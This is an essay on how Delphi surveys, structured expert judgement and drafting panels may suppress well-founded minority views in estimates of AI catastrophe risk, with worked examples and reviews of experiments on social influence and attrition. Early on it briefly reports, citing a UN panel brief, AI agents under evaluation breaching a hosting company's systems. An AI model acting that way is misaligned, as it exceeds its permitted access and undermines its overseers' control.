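# Does consensus-seeking expert elicitation suppress informative dissent about AI risk?

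## How expert groups are questioned, and when dissent carries information

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting judgements, often as probabilities, from people who know a subject on which data are scarce. American military planners began using it in the early 1950s, many other fields followed, and in the past few years researchers and governments have used it to assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some organisers question the experts once and publish the answers. Others question the same people several times, showing them the group's views between rounds, or seat them on a committee that has to agree on one text. The answers then usually converge, perhaps because the experts have learned from one another, or perhaps because those with unusual views have simply given way. The difference matters because a person with an unusual view sometimes knows something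 that the rest do not.

AI risk is a hard case for this kind of questioning, mainly because there are so few base rates, meaning records of how often similar events have happened. There is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the record of house fires that insurers can use. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly established in 2025, published a brief on the loss of human control over AI. The brief was built around one event, in which AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel neither predicts severe loss of control nor takes the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. That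 seems the right attitude to a single case, but it leaves the probability of severe loss of control highly uncertain.

With so little data to go on, experts disagree widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. A government that trusted the lowest estimates would do almost nothing about extinction risk, while one that trusted the highest would work on little else. Kauk also notes that estimates from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record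 in forecasting tournaments, differ from those of specialists by a factor of about ten.

When the UN panel released its first report in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) observed that governments were already making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, good policy needs scientific evidence, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may miss its chance to act. Governments therefore rely on a panel's judgement in place of data. If a well-founded minority view is lost within the panel, the people who rely on the result have no data that would reveal the omission.

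### Four ways of asking

The simplest procedure is the one-off survey, like the one by Grace and colleagues. Each expert answers once, alone, without seeing anyone else's answer, so nobody can yield to the others. The data keep the full spread of answers, even if a newspaper later prints only the median. But an expert who has overlooked a strong argument or misunderstood the question has no chance to find out.

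The Delphi method provides that occasion. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that worked for the US Air Force. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) recounts its first use, in which experts took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions output by a set amount. The seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The spread shrank from a hundredfold to about twofold, but nobody ever found out whether the narrower range contained the true number.

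The report, which heise online dates to November 1951, stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey, however, later gave 1953 as the year he and Helmer introduced feedback between rounds. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented the method in the open literature as a way to get the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts.

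Why not just put the experts in a room? Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, who ran one of the famous early studies with Helmer, explains that the RAND researchers distrusted rooms. The loudest voice could beat the soundest argument, and people were reluctant to abandon in front of their peers an opinion they had already stated. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features meant to deal with this:

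- **Anonymity.** Experts answer by questionnaire, and nobody learns who said what, which weakens the pull of dominant individuals.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers. This cuts out what Dalkey called noise, the talk about personal and group interests that fills real meetings.
- **A statistical group answer.** The result is a figure computed from the last round, usually the median. Nobody has to agree with anybody for there to be a result, and Dalkey thought this relieved the pressure to conform.

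*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes a typical exercise. In the first round, the experts give their estimates. The organisers calculate the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), send both to the experts, and invite revisions. In later rounds, they ask anyone whose answer is far from the median to justify it. They circulate a summary of the justifications, collect and circulate counter-arguments, and ask for estimates again.

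Gordon gives the example of a hypothetical panel estimating the date of the first crewed landing on Mars. An expert who expects a late date argues that robots can do whatever astronauts can, so there is little reason to pay for astronauts. In the next round, another expert may reply that some engineering work, or building habitats, will need people on site. The organisers write up the experts' reasons themselves so that no one gains an advantage by writing persuasively.

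*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) has the same rule. It invites respondents outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers, but doesn't require those inside it to give reasons. This is how a lone expert gets a hearing, and it is probably the best feature of the design. But it also slightly discourages lone dissent, since the quickest way to avoid writing a justification is to move into the range.

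People who use the Delphi method also disagree about what it is for. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that there was no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinion in the final round was the normal outcome. Gordon counts the arguments for extreme positions among the useful products of a study, whether or not the group reaches consensus. But in *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, facilitators repeat the rounds until they reach "a satisfactory level of consensus", meaning that the answers vary little enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which took 272 experts through three rounds on 24 AI risks in late 2025, describes Delphi as a method that builds consensus, though the study also aimed to bring real disagreement to the surface. A persistent dissenter can prolong a study that stops only when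 the spread is small enough, whereas a study with a fixed number of rounds records her answer as one more data point.

Structured expert judgement relies much less on persuasion. Analysts collect a probability distribution from each expert and combine the distributions by a stated rule. Often they also ask test questions, to which they know the answers and the experts do not, and give more weight to the experts who do well. Delphi organisers mostly weight everyone equally, though they can also weight by measured performance (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*). Performance weighting is promising for dissenters, because their influence depends on their scores and not on how many people agree with them. But test questions must already have answers, and it is far from obvious that experts who do well on questions about last year's chip sales or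 benchmark results will also do well on questions about human extinction from AI.

Members of a drafting panel, such as those who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), have to agree on a text, and agreement can mean only that nobody objects strongly enough to hold it up. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is also a drafting panel. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) includes a disclaimer that presents the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member need endorse every point. This tells readers that some members may disagree with something, but not who, how many, or about what. The panel's mandate, however, is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

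Bolger and colleagues classify procedures for questioning groups by how much information the members exchange and how much say they have in the final decision. An opinion poll is low on both, a freely talking group that must reach a consensus is high on both, and Delphi is around the middle. Exchange can let a dissenter teach the others what she knows, but it also lets them pressure her to agree. Bolger and colleagues also cite experiments in which group members dwelt on what everyone already knew and failed to mention information that no one else had.

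### Convergence, consensus and informative dissent

Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next, whatever its cause. It is very common. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most of RAND's trials a wide spread in the first round shrank in later rounds. Consensus is agreement as a particular procedure defines it, such as 70% of the panel choosing the same answer or nobody objecting to a text. A panel can have either without the other. The seven bomb experts converged a great deal and still differed by a factor of two at the end. If eight of ten people on a panel give the same answer from the start, the panel passes a 70% threshold without anyone changing their mind.

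A group can converge without becoming more accurate. Dalkey acknowledged in 1969 that convergence would be undesirable if it moved a group away from the correct answer. He could check for this because he had mostly asked students almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and the group's median improved more often than not. He had written in 1967 that when there is no answer to check against, one can say only that opinions converge. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such answer.

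So the cause of the convergence matters a great deal. Dalkey said that social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passed on in the feedback had all clearly contributed, but he could not say how much each did. Psychologists make a related distinction between informational influence, where someone changes an answer because other people's answers or reasons are evidence about the truth, and normative influence, or conformity, where someone changes it to fit in, without having received any reason to think it wrong.

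Saeri and colleagues expect the Delphi format to reduce conformity. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) are less confident. They reviewed the social psychology and concluded that both kinds of pressure towards consensus persist in Delphi, and that this pressure can make the result less accurate when a minority has a valid point. Only experiments on opinion change can show how strong that pressure is.

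Informative dissent is a minority judgement that rests on evidence or reasoning the majority has not taken into account. It can still be mistaken, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. A wild guess that turns out to be right does not count, because nobody could have learned anything from it beforehand.

### Ten experts

Suppose nine experts have read the same studies, and each puts the probability of some AI catastrophe at 2%. A tenth has read those studies too, but she has also seen independent evidence, such as the unpublished results of a safety test. Those results are 20 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as they are if it is not. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 20, a number statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

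A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 40 to 98, so the tenth expert's probability is 40 / (40 + 98), or about 29%.

The median of the ten answers is 2%, and the mean is (9 × 2% + 29%) / 10 = 4.7%. The answer that uses all the group's evidence is the tenth expert's 29%, because she has everything the other nine have plus a test result. The median would still be 2% if she had said 99%. The mean does move, but a reader who sees only 4.7% would not guess that a test result was behind it. The extreme value is the only sound one in this panel, although OTexts's warning to facilitators that extreme values can distort the final forecast is often good advice.

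The arithmetic depends heavily on the nine having read the same studies, so that together they have no more evidence than any one of them. If each had instead moved from 10% to 2% because of a separate, independent finding, each finding would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.18, and the nine ratios multiplied together would come to roughly one in four million. The tenth expert's factor of 20 would do little to offset that, and the combined probability would be below one in a million. A large majority can therefore be overwhelming evidence or barely any, depending on where its members got their views, which a headcount doesn't show.

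In his own study, Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 large language models. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. If so, the 241 answers add little information to those polls, and their closer agreement is not evidence that they are more accurate. Human experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

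Suppose the ten numbers are the same, but the tenth expert has no special evidence. She misread the question, which was about the next five years, and answered for the whole century. When she sees from the feedback how far her answer is from the others, she rereads the question and changes her answer to 2%. In this case, convergence improves the group's estimate.

Saeri and colleagues call this sort of disagreement artificial, and they used Delphi partly to remove it. Their own questionnaire could easily produce it. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale did not cover harm to an AI system, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgement of the risk's importance. The top of the scale, "catastrophic", was also broad, covering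 either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Two experts with identical beliefs about the future could have given quite different numbers, depending on which of these they had in mind.

Each story could also have gone the other way:

| What lies behind the tenth expert's 29% | What happens between rounds | Panel's final answer | Answer that uses all the evidence |
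|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The nine hear it and accept it | 29% | 29% |
| Independent evidence | She gives way | 2% | 29% |
| A misread question | She corrects herself | 2% | 2% |
| A misread question | The nine defer to her | 29% | 2% |

In every row the spread falls from 27 percentage points to zero, so the amount of convergence can't show whether a panel has got better or worse. The panel whose dissenter gives in and the panel whose dissenter corrects a mistake produce identical numbers in both rounds, and we could tell them apart only by the reasons people gave. The case in which nine people defer to a mistake is more plausible than it looks. Dalkey remarked that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, and that people tend to forget this when they praise groups.

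Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. If 29% is correct, there is still a 71% chance that the catastrophe won't happen, in which case the nine who said 2% will feel they were right.

### Where a dissenting view can disappear

Suppose the tenth expert does have her test results. They can fail to reach the reader at six points. In revision, she may move towards the median although nobody has given her a reason to. She may drop out. Linstone and Turoff's common causes of failure include ignoring disagreements, so that discouraged dissenters leave and an "artificial consensus" remains. If she stays, the organisers may declare consensus despite her disagreement because nine out of ten experts is enough to meet their threshold. If they average the estimates, her 29% becomes part of a group figure of 4.7%. On a drafting panel, her colleagues may tone her point down until the sentence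 is acceptable to everyone but no longer informative. At publication, the editors may print the group's figure in the summary and leave her reasons in an appendix or a file they never release.

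## Why panellists change their answers between rounds

In a simple model of revision, each expert sees the group's median and moves her answer a fraction *w* of the way towards it. If her first answer is *x* and the median is *m*, her second answer is *x* + *w*(*m* − *x*). She ignores the group if *w* = 0 and copies the median if *w* = 1.

Suppose five experts estimate how many years will pass before some event, and answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30. The median is 4. If *w* is 0.5, the expert who said 30 lowers their estimate by 13 years, while nobody else moves by more than one. The last row of the table shows what happens if the organisers send out the mean instead of the median.

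| | Estimates | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 3, 4, 5, 30 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Second round, halfway to the median | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 17 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Second round, halfway to the mean | 5.4, 5.9, 6.4, 6.9, 19.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |

With median feedback, the gap between the highest and lowest answers halves, from 28 years to 14, whenever the event actually happens. If it is really 4 years away, the experts' average error falls from 6 years to 3. If it is 30 years away, the one expert who had it right is now 13 years too low, and the mean answer goes from 21.2 years too low to 23.6 years too low.

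The median stays at 4 either way, and the same would happen with other numbers. If panellists only move towards the median and nobody passes it, those below it stay below and those above it stay above, even if some move further than others. A panel that did nothing else could go through ten rounds and publish the same median it had after the first, with a much narrower range around it. The median can improve only if someone crosses it or the person in the middle moves, and seeing the median gives neither of them a reason to do so.

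Showing panellists the mean raises the median to 6.4 years, which makes it more accurate if the true value is above 5.2 years and less accurate if it is below. The choice of which average to show can therefore determine which way a panel's estimates move.

*Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) reports a computer simulation of a closely related model. The simulated experts started with random ratings on a ten-point scale, then moved some fraction of the way towards the average of the nearest cluster of answers. With 20 experts and 12 questions, the share of pairs who gave the same rating in the third round varied by 48 percentage points, depending on how far the experts conformed. Because the starting ratings were random, none of that agreement came from knowledge.

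### Holdouts and swingers

Bolger and Wright say that for revision to make a group more accurate, people further from the truth must change their answers more than people nearer to it, and the answers must generally move towards the truth. Dalkey had a similar theory, which works if the people who keep their answers ("holdouts") mostly know more than those who revise them ("swingers"). In experiments at RAND in 1968, he found that the size of a person's revision depended on how far her answer was from both the group's median and the true answer.

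The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the truth is 30 years and the expert who gave that answer is a perfect holdout. The other four, all swingers, move halfway to the median of 4. The panel's mean then rises only from 8.8 to 9.0, because the right people moved, but towards one another. If they had moved halfway to 30 instead, the mean would have reached 19.4 and the median 17, but a median of 4 gives them no reason to do that.

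The first condition can fail too. Some people hold out because they know more, but others are stubborn or have an employer who would prefer a particular answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) turns Dalkey's hope into a method, proposing to use the people who resist influence to improve the group's estimate. The idea is attractive to anyone who wants to protect dissent, but it depends on resistance being a sign of knowledge.

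*w* also varies between people. In an experiment on estimating large quantities, *Crowd control* (2021) reports that people gave others' estimates more weight the further those estimates lay from their own, though some earlier studies had found the opposite at very large distances. If the first pattern holds on expert panels, the person with the most unusual view has the largest *w*. This is good if she has misread the question, but if she has evidence that nobody else has seen, the panel's most valuable answer is also the one most likely to move toward the others.

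### Learning from the group and giving way to it

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational from normative influence. They were responding to Solomon Asch's experiments, in which one real participant judged a simple stimulus after the experimenter's confederates had all given an obviously wrong answer. The influence is informational if the participant goes along because she thinks the others may have better eyesight, and normative if she can see that they are wrong but goes along to avoid standing out.

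Anonymity should weaken the second motive, but not the first. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions and saw only a summary of the group's answers. They still influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions, which a person can in principle answer alone. Whether the group ended up more accurate depended on how misleading the question was.

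It can be reasonable for a panellist to move towards a number given without reasons. Philosophers have long debated what an expert should do when an equally competent colleague disagrees with her. Some think she should keep her view, others that she should suspend judgement, and those who hold conciliatory views think she should move towards her colleague under certain conditions. Lalumera, in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, finds that moderate conciliatory views describe how Delphi panellists behave better than the rival views do.

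But panellists can destroy information even when they revise their answers for good reasons. In the earlier example, one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 29% because of an unpublished safety test, while her nine colleagues say 2%. If the feedback consists of a median, she can't tell whether the others have never heard of the test or have found a flaw in it. If she thinks they have probably found a flaw, she should lower her estimate. She might sincerely change her mind, with no wish to please anyone, and the panel would still lose its only piece of independent evidence. The value of informational influence therefore depends on the information in the feedback, though discussions of Delphi tend to treat it as the good kind of influence.

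The answers alone can't show which kind of influence was at work, so experimenters have to vary the conditions. They can pay people for accuracy alone, so that nobody gains by agreeing. They can tell some people that the "group median" is a random number, which should stop anyone who was treating it as evidence from moving towards it. Or they can ask the question again in private a month later, when people who learned something will probably keep their new answers and those who gave way may return to their old ones.

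Written reasons also help, though people are more likely to write that they had overlooked a study than that they felt awkward about being the odd one out. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* (2020) examines why people changed their scores in Delphi surveys used to choose outcomes for clinical research. The two important drivers were time to reflect and "vicarious thinking", or thinking about why other people care about something, which seeing other participants' scores encouraged. Neither sounds much like conformity, but vicarious thinking isn't quite the same as receiving evidence either.

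### What false results and large majorities do

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's 1975 collection, came close to a direct test. They asked a class of 21 people to rate the importance of nine goals for a hypothetical transport project. After the first round, they showed the class a doctored histogram for one goal, keeping construction and operating costs down, with a mean far from the real one. They chose that goal because the class already largely agreed about it.

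In the second round, a number of people moved towards the false mean. After they saw that round's results, the ratings returned close to their starting level in the third round, but stayed slightly lower for the rest of the exercise. The experimenters concluded that most respondents wanted to be closer to the perceived consensus.

That is a lot to conclude from one goal and 21 people, since participants who believed the false average would have taken it as evidence. The question does support the experimenters' reading, however. Participants knew better than their classmates how much they themselves cared about construction costs, so their classmates' ratings gave them little reason to change their own. The people who conformed most were also less satisfied with the exercise. The experimenters worried that anonymity had made it easy for participants to change their answers without changing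 their minds, which would produce a consensus that disappears when somebody acts on it. The participants had worked quickly and written few comments, so most of their feedback had been histograms. *Delphi Critique* makes the harsher charge that the method in general yields "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

Working professionals also change their answers when shown only numbers. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios Cerrejón, Guilera Ferré and colleagues, 2021) analysed five three-round Delphis with 628 mental health experts in total. The experts judged whether each category in a list was relevant, and before the third round they saw what percentage of the panel had said yes in the second. When that figure was 75% or more, opinion moved further towards the group, but when it was lower, individual opinions tended to move against the group and agreement fell. The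 experts' backgrounds made no significant difference.

On this evidence, a view held by one panellist in ten will probably lose support between rounds, while a view held by four in ten may gain some. It's hard to say how much of this is conformity, because a 90% majority puts more pressure on a dissenter than a 60% majority but is also stronger evidence. Nobody could check which answers were right, because there is no answer key for relevance. The distinction may not matter much for lone dissenters, since both the pressure and the evidence push them towards the majority.

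### Does Delphi improve accuracy?

In experiments, Delphi groups have usually done better than a simple average of independent answers, which we would not expect if panellists were merely herding. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat such averages in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

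The score of twelve to two does not by itself show that feedback helps, because members of a Delphi group answer more than once, and people often improve on their first answer just by thinking again. The right control is a group that answers the same number of times but sees no feedback between rounds. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) discusses two studies from the 1980s with such a control, in which feedback either added nothing or did harm. A later study, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005), examined the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites its finding that feedback of either statistics or arguments worked better than no feedback.

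More rounds don't reliably bring more accuracy. Rowe and Wright cite one experiment in which estimates improved up to the fourth round but not after it, and another in which accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. In an online game described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), people judged proportions in groups of six. Their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw one another's answers, but only to 9.8 after the second time. The spread of answers can keep shrinking after accuracy stops improving, so the later rounds of a long Delphi may well add only agreement. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to run extra rounds to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

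*Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011) also asks whether the process simply induces consensus. Panellists forecast Australian rules football matches, and those who were less confident than the others were more likely to change their minds, as Dalkey's theory requires if confidence goes with knowledge. But the researchers compared the forecasts with expert pundits' expectations rather than match results, because even a good forecaster will be wrong when there is an upset. This is a sensible way to remove luck but a poor way to study informative dissent, since a panellist who knew something the pundits didn't would count as mistaken and would appear to improve by abandoning her view.

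Bolger and Wright warn that panellists may read a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, even though it is not a valid sign of expertise. An expert who writes "I am 95% sure" may then sway people who should be listening to a hesitant colleague with better data. Delphi was meant to stop the most forceful panellists from dominating the group, and an organiser who circulates confidence ratings risks restoring their influence.

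By contrast, the same review also reports that people who receive advice usually change their answers too little, because they give too much weight to their own opinion. A later experiment by Bolger and colleagues (2023) shows how strongly people can resist changing their answers. The researchers recruited 252 people online and asked each of them ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each participant then saw between 6 and 18 answers from an earlier group, with reasons, and two-thirds of these always contradicted the participant's own answer.

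At most, little more than one answer in ten changed. Changes for the better roughly cancelled out changes for the worse, so accuracy didn't improve. Most participants had started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, so the artificial majority was often pushing them towards the wrong one, and their resistance may have been good judgement. The researchers also note that participants couldn't move partway on a yes-or-no question, and that real Delphi panels usually show much more change.

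In that experiment, some participants saw three different arguments for each side, while others saw versions of a single argument repeatedly. The variety of arguments had no significant effect of its own on how often participants changed their answers, although three arguments should have moved them more than one if they were weighing evidence. Participants who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often.

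### Reasons or averages

The content of the feedback probably matters more for informative dissent than anything else about the method. If one expert on a panel of ten bases her answer on a safety test that the other nine don't know about, they can't learn about the test from the panel's median, but they might if they also see her reasons.

Rowe and Wright tested this in an experiment published in 1996. One group made forecasts and then made them again without feedback. A second group saw means and medians between rounds, and a third saw other people's reasons without any averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved most. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to improve accuracy.

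Rowe and Wright infer that normative influence moves people more than informational influence does, but that informational influence does more good. The second claim seems right, and it is a good argument for circulating reasons. The experiment is rather weak evidence for the first, because the people who saw nothing between rounds also made larger changes than those who read reasons, and they had nobody to conform to. Perhaps reading arguments steadied people, or reminded them that the question was hard, while those with nothing new to read just tinkered with their numbers. A person can also follow an average because she takes it for evidence, as the panel with the safety test shows.

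Giving panellists reasons hasn't improved accuracy in every experiment. Rowe and Wright cite a 1974 study in which averages with reasons led to more accurate judgements than averages alone. But one of the two 1980s studies in which feedback didn't help included some written arguments, and accuracy didn't improve in the 2023 experiment either, though every answer came with a reason. Giving panellists bad reasons is presumably worse than giving them none. On one of the ten questions in the 2023 experiment, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better, so some of the arguments were persuasive but wrong.

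Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking all panellists for their reasons, not only those whose forecasts fall outside the middle half, because people who give similar forecasts may have different reasons for them. This would also let the tenth expert see whether her nine colleagues are relying on the same two papers or on nine separate findings. Bolger and Wright go further and want organisers to draw out detailed reasoning and make sure that panellists evaluate all of it.

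### When crowds become less diverse

Two well-known experiments seem to contradict each other on whether people should see one another's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students at ETH Zurich sat in separate cubicles, twelve to a session. Each student gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006 (198). Between estimates, the students saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the average of all twelve on another two, and every individual estimate on the other two. The researchers paid students only for accuracy.

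Whenever the students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the groups did not become noticeably more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates. On a scale from 0 (the truth lies outside all twelve estimates) to 6 (it lies right in the middle), seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point. A minister who used the range of such a group's answers as a guide to what might happen would be more likely to miss the truth after the exchange than before it.

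A piece of algebra in the paper helps to explain what went on. For any set of estimates,

(truth − mean)² = average of (truth − estimate)² − variance of the estimates.

The group's error equals the average individual error minus the group's diversity. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen by the same amount. So on average, students got closer to the truth by moving towards the others, and they had good reason to move. But the group as a whole learned nothing, because the students had exchanged only their existing guesses. This makes it hard for an observer to tell whether people are correcting mistakes or herding, because every student could behave sensibly and the group would still end up as wrong as before and much more confident.

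The paper contains one hint of social discomfort. The students' first estimates, made before they had seen any feedback, were less spread out when feedback was to follow a question than when it was not, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may have expected to feel uneasy if others saw them give an outlandish number. If so, some dissent disappears before the first round, and comparing the first round with the last will not reveal it.

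Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable result. They conclude that, under general conditions, influence produces better group judgements than independence does. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition without influence. In a centralised network, a few people's answers reach a large share of the others, while nobody in a decentralised network has that reach. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, and seeing others' answers made the group more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

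Dalkey's holdouts offer a natural explanation. If people who know more revise less, and everyone has equal reach, the group's average gradually moves towards the answers of those who know more. In a centralised network, it moves towards the answers of whoever is at the centre, whether or not they are well informed. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds.

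That can't be the full explanation, because the students in Zurich had no dominant member either. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Almaatouq and his co-authors reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that network structure alone doesn't determine the effect of social influence. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) suggests that the pattern of first answers is part of the explanation. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer had already argued from a mathematical model, in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), that whether social influence is good or bad depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was at the start.

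Mean feedback moved the median of the five experts at the beginning of this section from 4 to 6.4. Whether that was an improvement depends on the true value. In Zurich, the students' typical guesses were too low and a few very high guesses pulled up the arithmetic mean, so the groups that saw the mean drifted slightly upwards, towards the truth. With different questions, the same feedback could have made their guesses less accurate.

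A Delphi panel that sees only medians is decentralised, since every answer counts equally. This should protect the panel from a dominant member, but it doesn't help if nearly everyone's first-round answer is wrong in the same direction.

### From students to experts on AI risk

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and many of the questions had answers that could be looked up in an almanac. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Rowe and Wright point out that someone who doesn't know Jupiter's diameter has little reason to defend her first guess, so she will drift towards the average, while an expert should keep her answer until she sees a good reason to change it. Student experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily experts give way. They may also understate how much feedback helps, because people who know little about a question have less to teach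 one another.

A 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, which Rowe and Wright describe, supports this. Panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds when the questions concerned their own fields, and less accurate when they didn't.

It is unclear which of these cases is closer to a panel on AI catastrophe, because the members know a great deal about AI but nobody has experienced such an event. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that expertise helps people assess the present more than it helps them predict change. An engineer may be an expert on how today's models behave but close to an amateur on the probability of human extinction by 2100. If so, she may change her answer to the second question as readily as a student would. She may also hold to it as firmly as the volunteers in the 2023 experiment did. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which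 forecasters and specialists argued about such risks without converging, suggests that some people do.

Experts' errors are also likely to differ from those of laboratory participants. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and averaging removes only the random error. Students guessing the number of murders in Switzerland make large random errors, so averaging can remove a lot of error. Experts who have read the same papers and trained in the same few departments probably share more of their errors. Convergence on such a panel would then improve accuracy less than it does in the laboratory, and a dissenter from outside that circle would be more useful.

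Laboratory subjects also have almost nothing at stake socially. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out competition, group pressure and the authority of people who claim to know. Experts on AI risk may work for competing companies, apply to the same funders or guess who wrote a comment from its style. These conditions probably make them at least as inclined to conform as laboratory subjects, although a public reputation for a particular view can also discourage them from changing their minds.

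Convergence very probably carries over to panels on AI risk, since it appears with students, bank questions and practising clinicians. The gains in accuracy are much less certain to carry over, because researchers have found them mainly on questions whose answers could be checked. Whatever the sample, showing an expert only her colleagues' median is a problem when she has evidence they lack, because it gives her a reason to doubt herself and gives them no reason to reconsider.

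## How drop-outs, thresholds and averages remove minority views

A minority view can also disappear from a panel's result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and 14 say 1% while six say 20%. Before the second round, two of the 14 and three of the six drop out, and everyone else repeats their first answer.

| | Say 1% | Say 20% | Share saying 1% | Mean |
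|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 14 | 6 | 70% | 6.7% |
| Second round | 12 | 3 | 80% | 4.8% |

The panel's mean fell from 6.7% to 4.8% between rounds because the people who left had given higher estimates on average. Their first-round mean was 12.4%, while the mean of those who stayed was 4.8% in both rounds. The panel also now meets an 80% threshold that it missed before, so it seems to have moved towards the lower figure. Methodologists call this attrition bias, which means that the people who leave differ from those who stay in a way that changes the result. Researchers can check for it by comparing the two groups' first-round answers.

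### Do dissenters leave more often?

Many researchers suspect that drop-outs remove minority views from expert panels, but few have tested this. Rowe and Wright cite a 1984 study by Bardecki as showing that panellists tend to drop out after each round, but they leave open who goes. Accuracy should improve if the worst panellists leave, but those who leave may simply be the busiest or the most impatient. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson warned in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* (2011) that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, which would make the final results exaggerate the consensus. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) give much the same warning in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* and add that researchers seldom report such changes in the panel openly.

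Two studies that compared participants who dropped out with those who stayed found no difference. In *Development of a standardised set of metrics for monitoring site performance*, 277 people, most with years of experience in clinical trials, completed the first round and 211 completed the third. There was no evidence that those who dropped out had scored the metrics differently. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* also reports no significant difference, although only 38 of 74 people returned for the second round.

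This is mildly reassuring, but neither topic seems likely to make anyone quit in protest. The second study also used a very strict significance test. By a rough calculation, leavers and stayers would have had to differ by about one standard deviation for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

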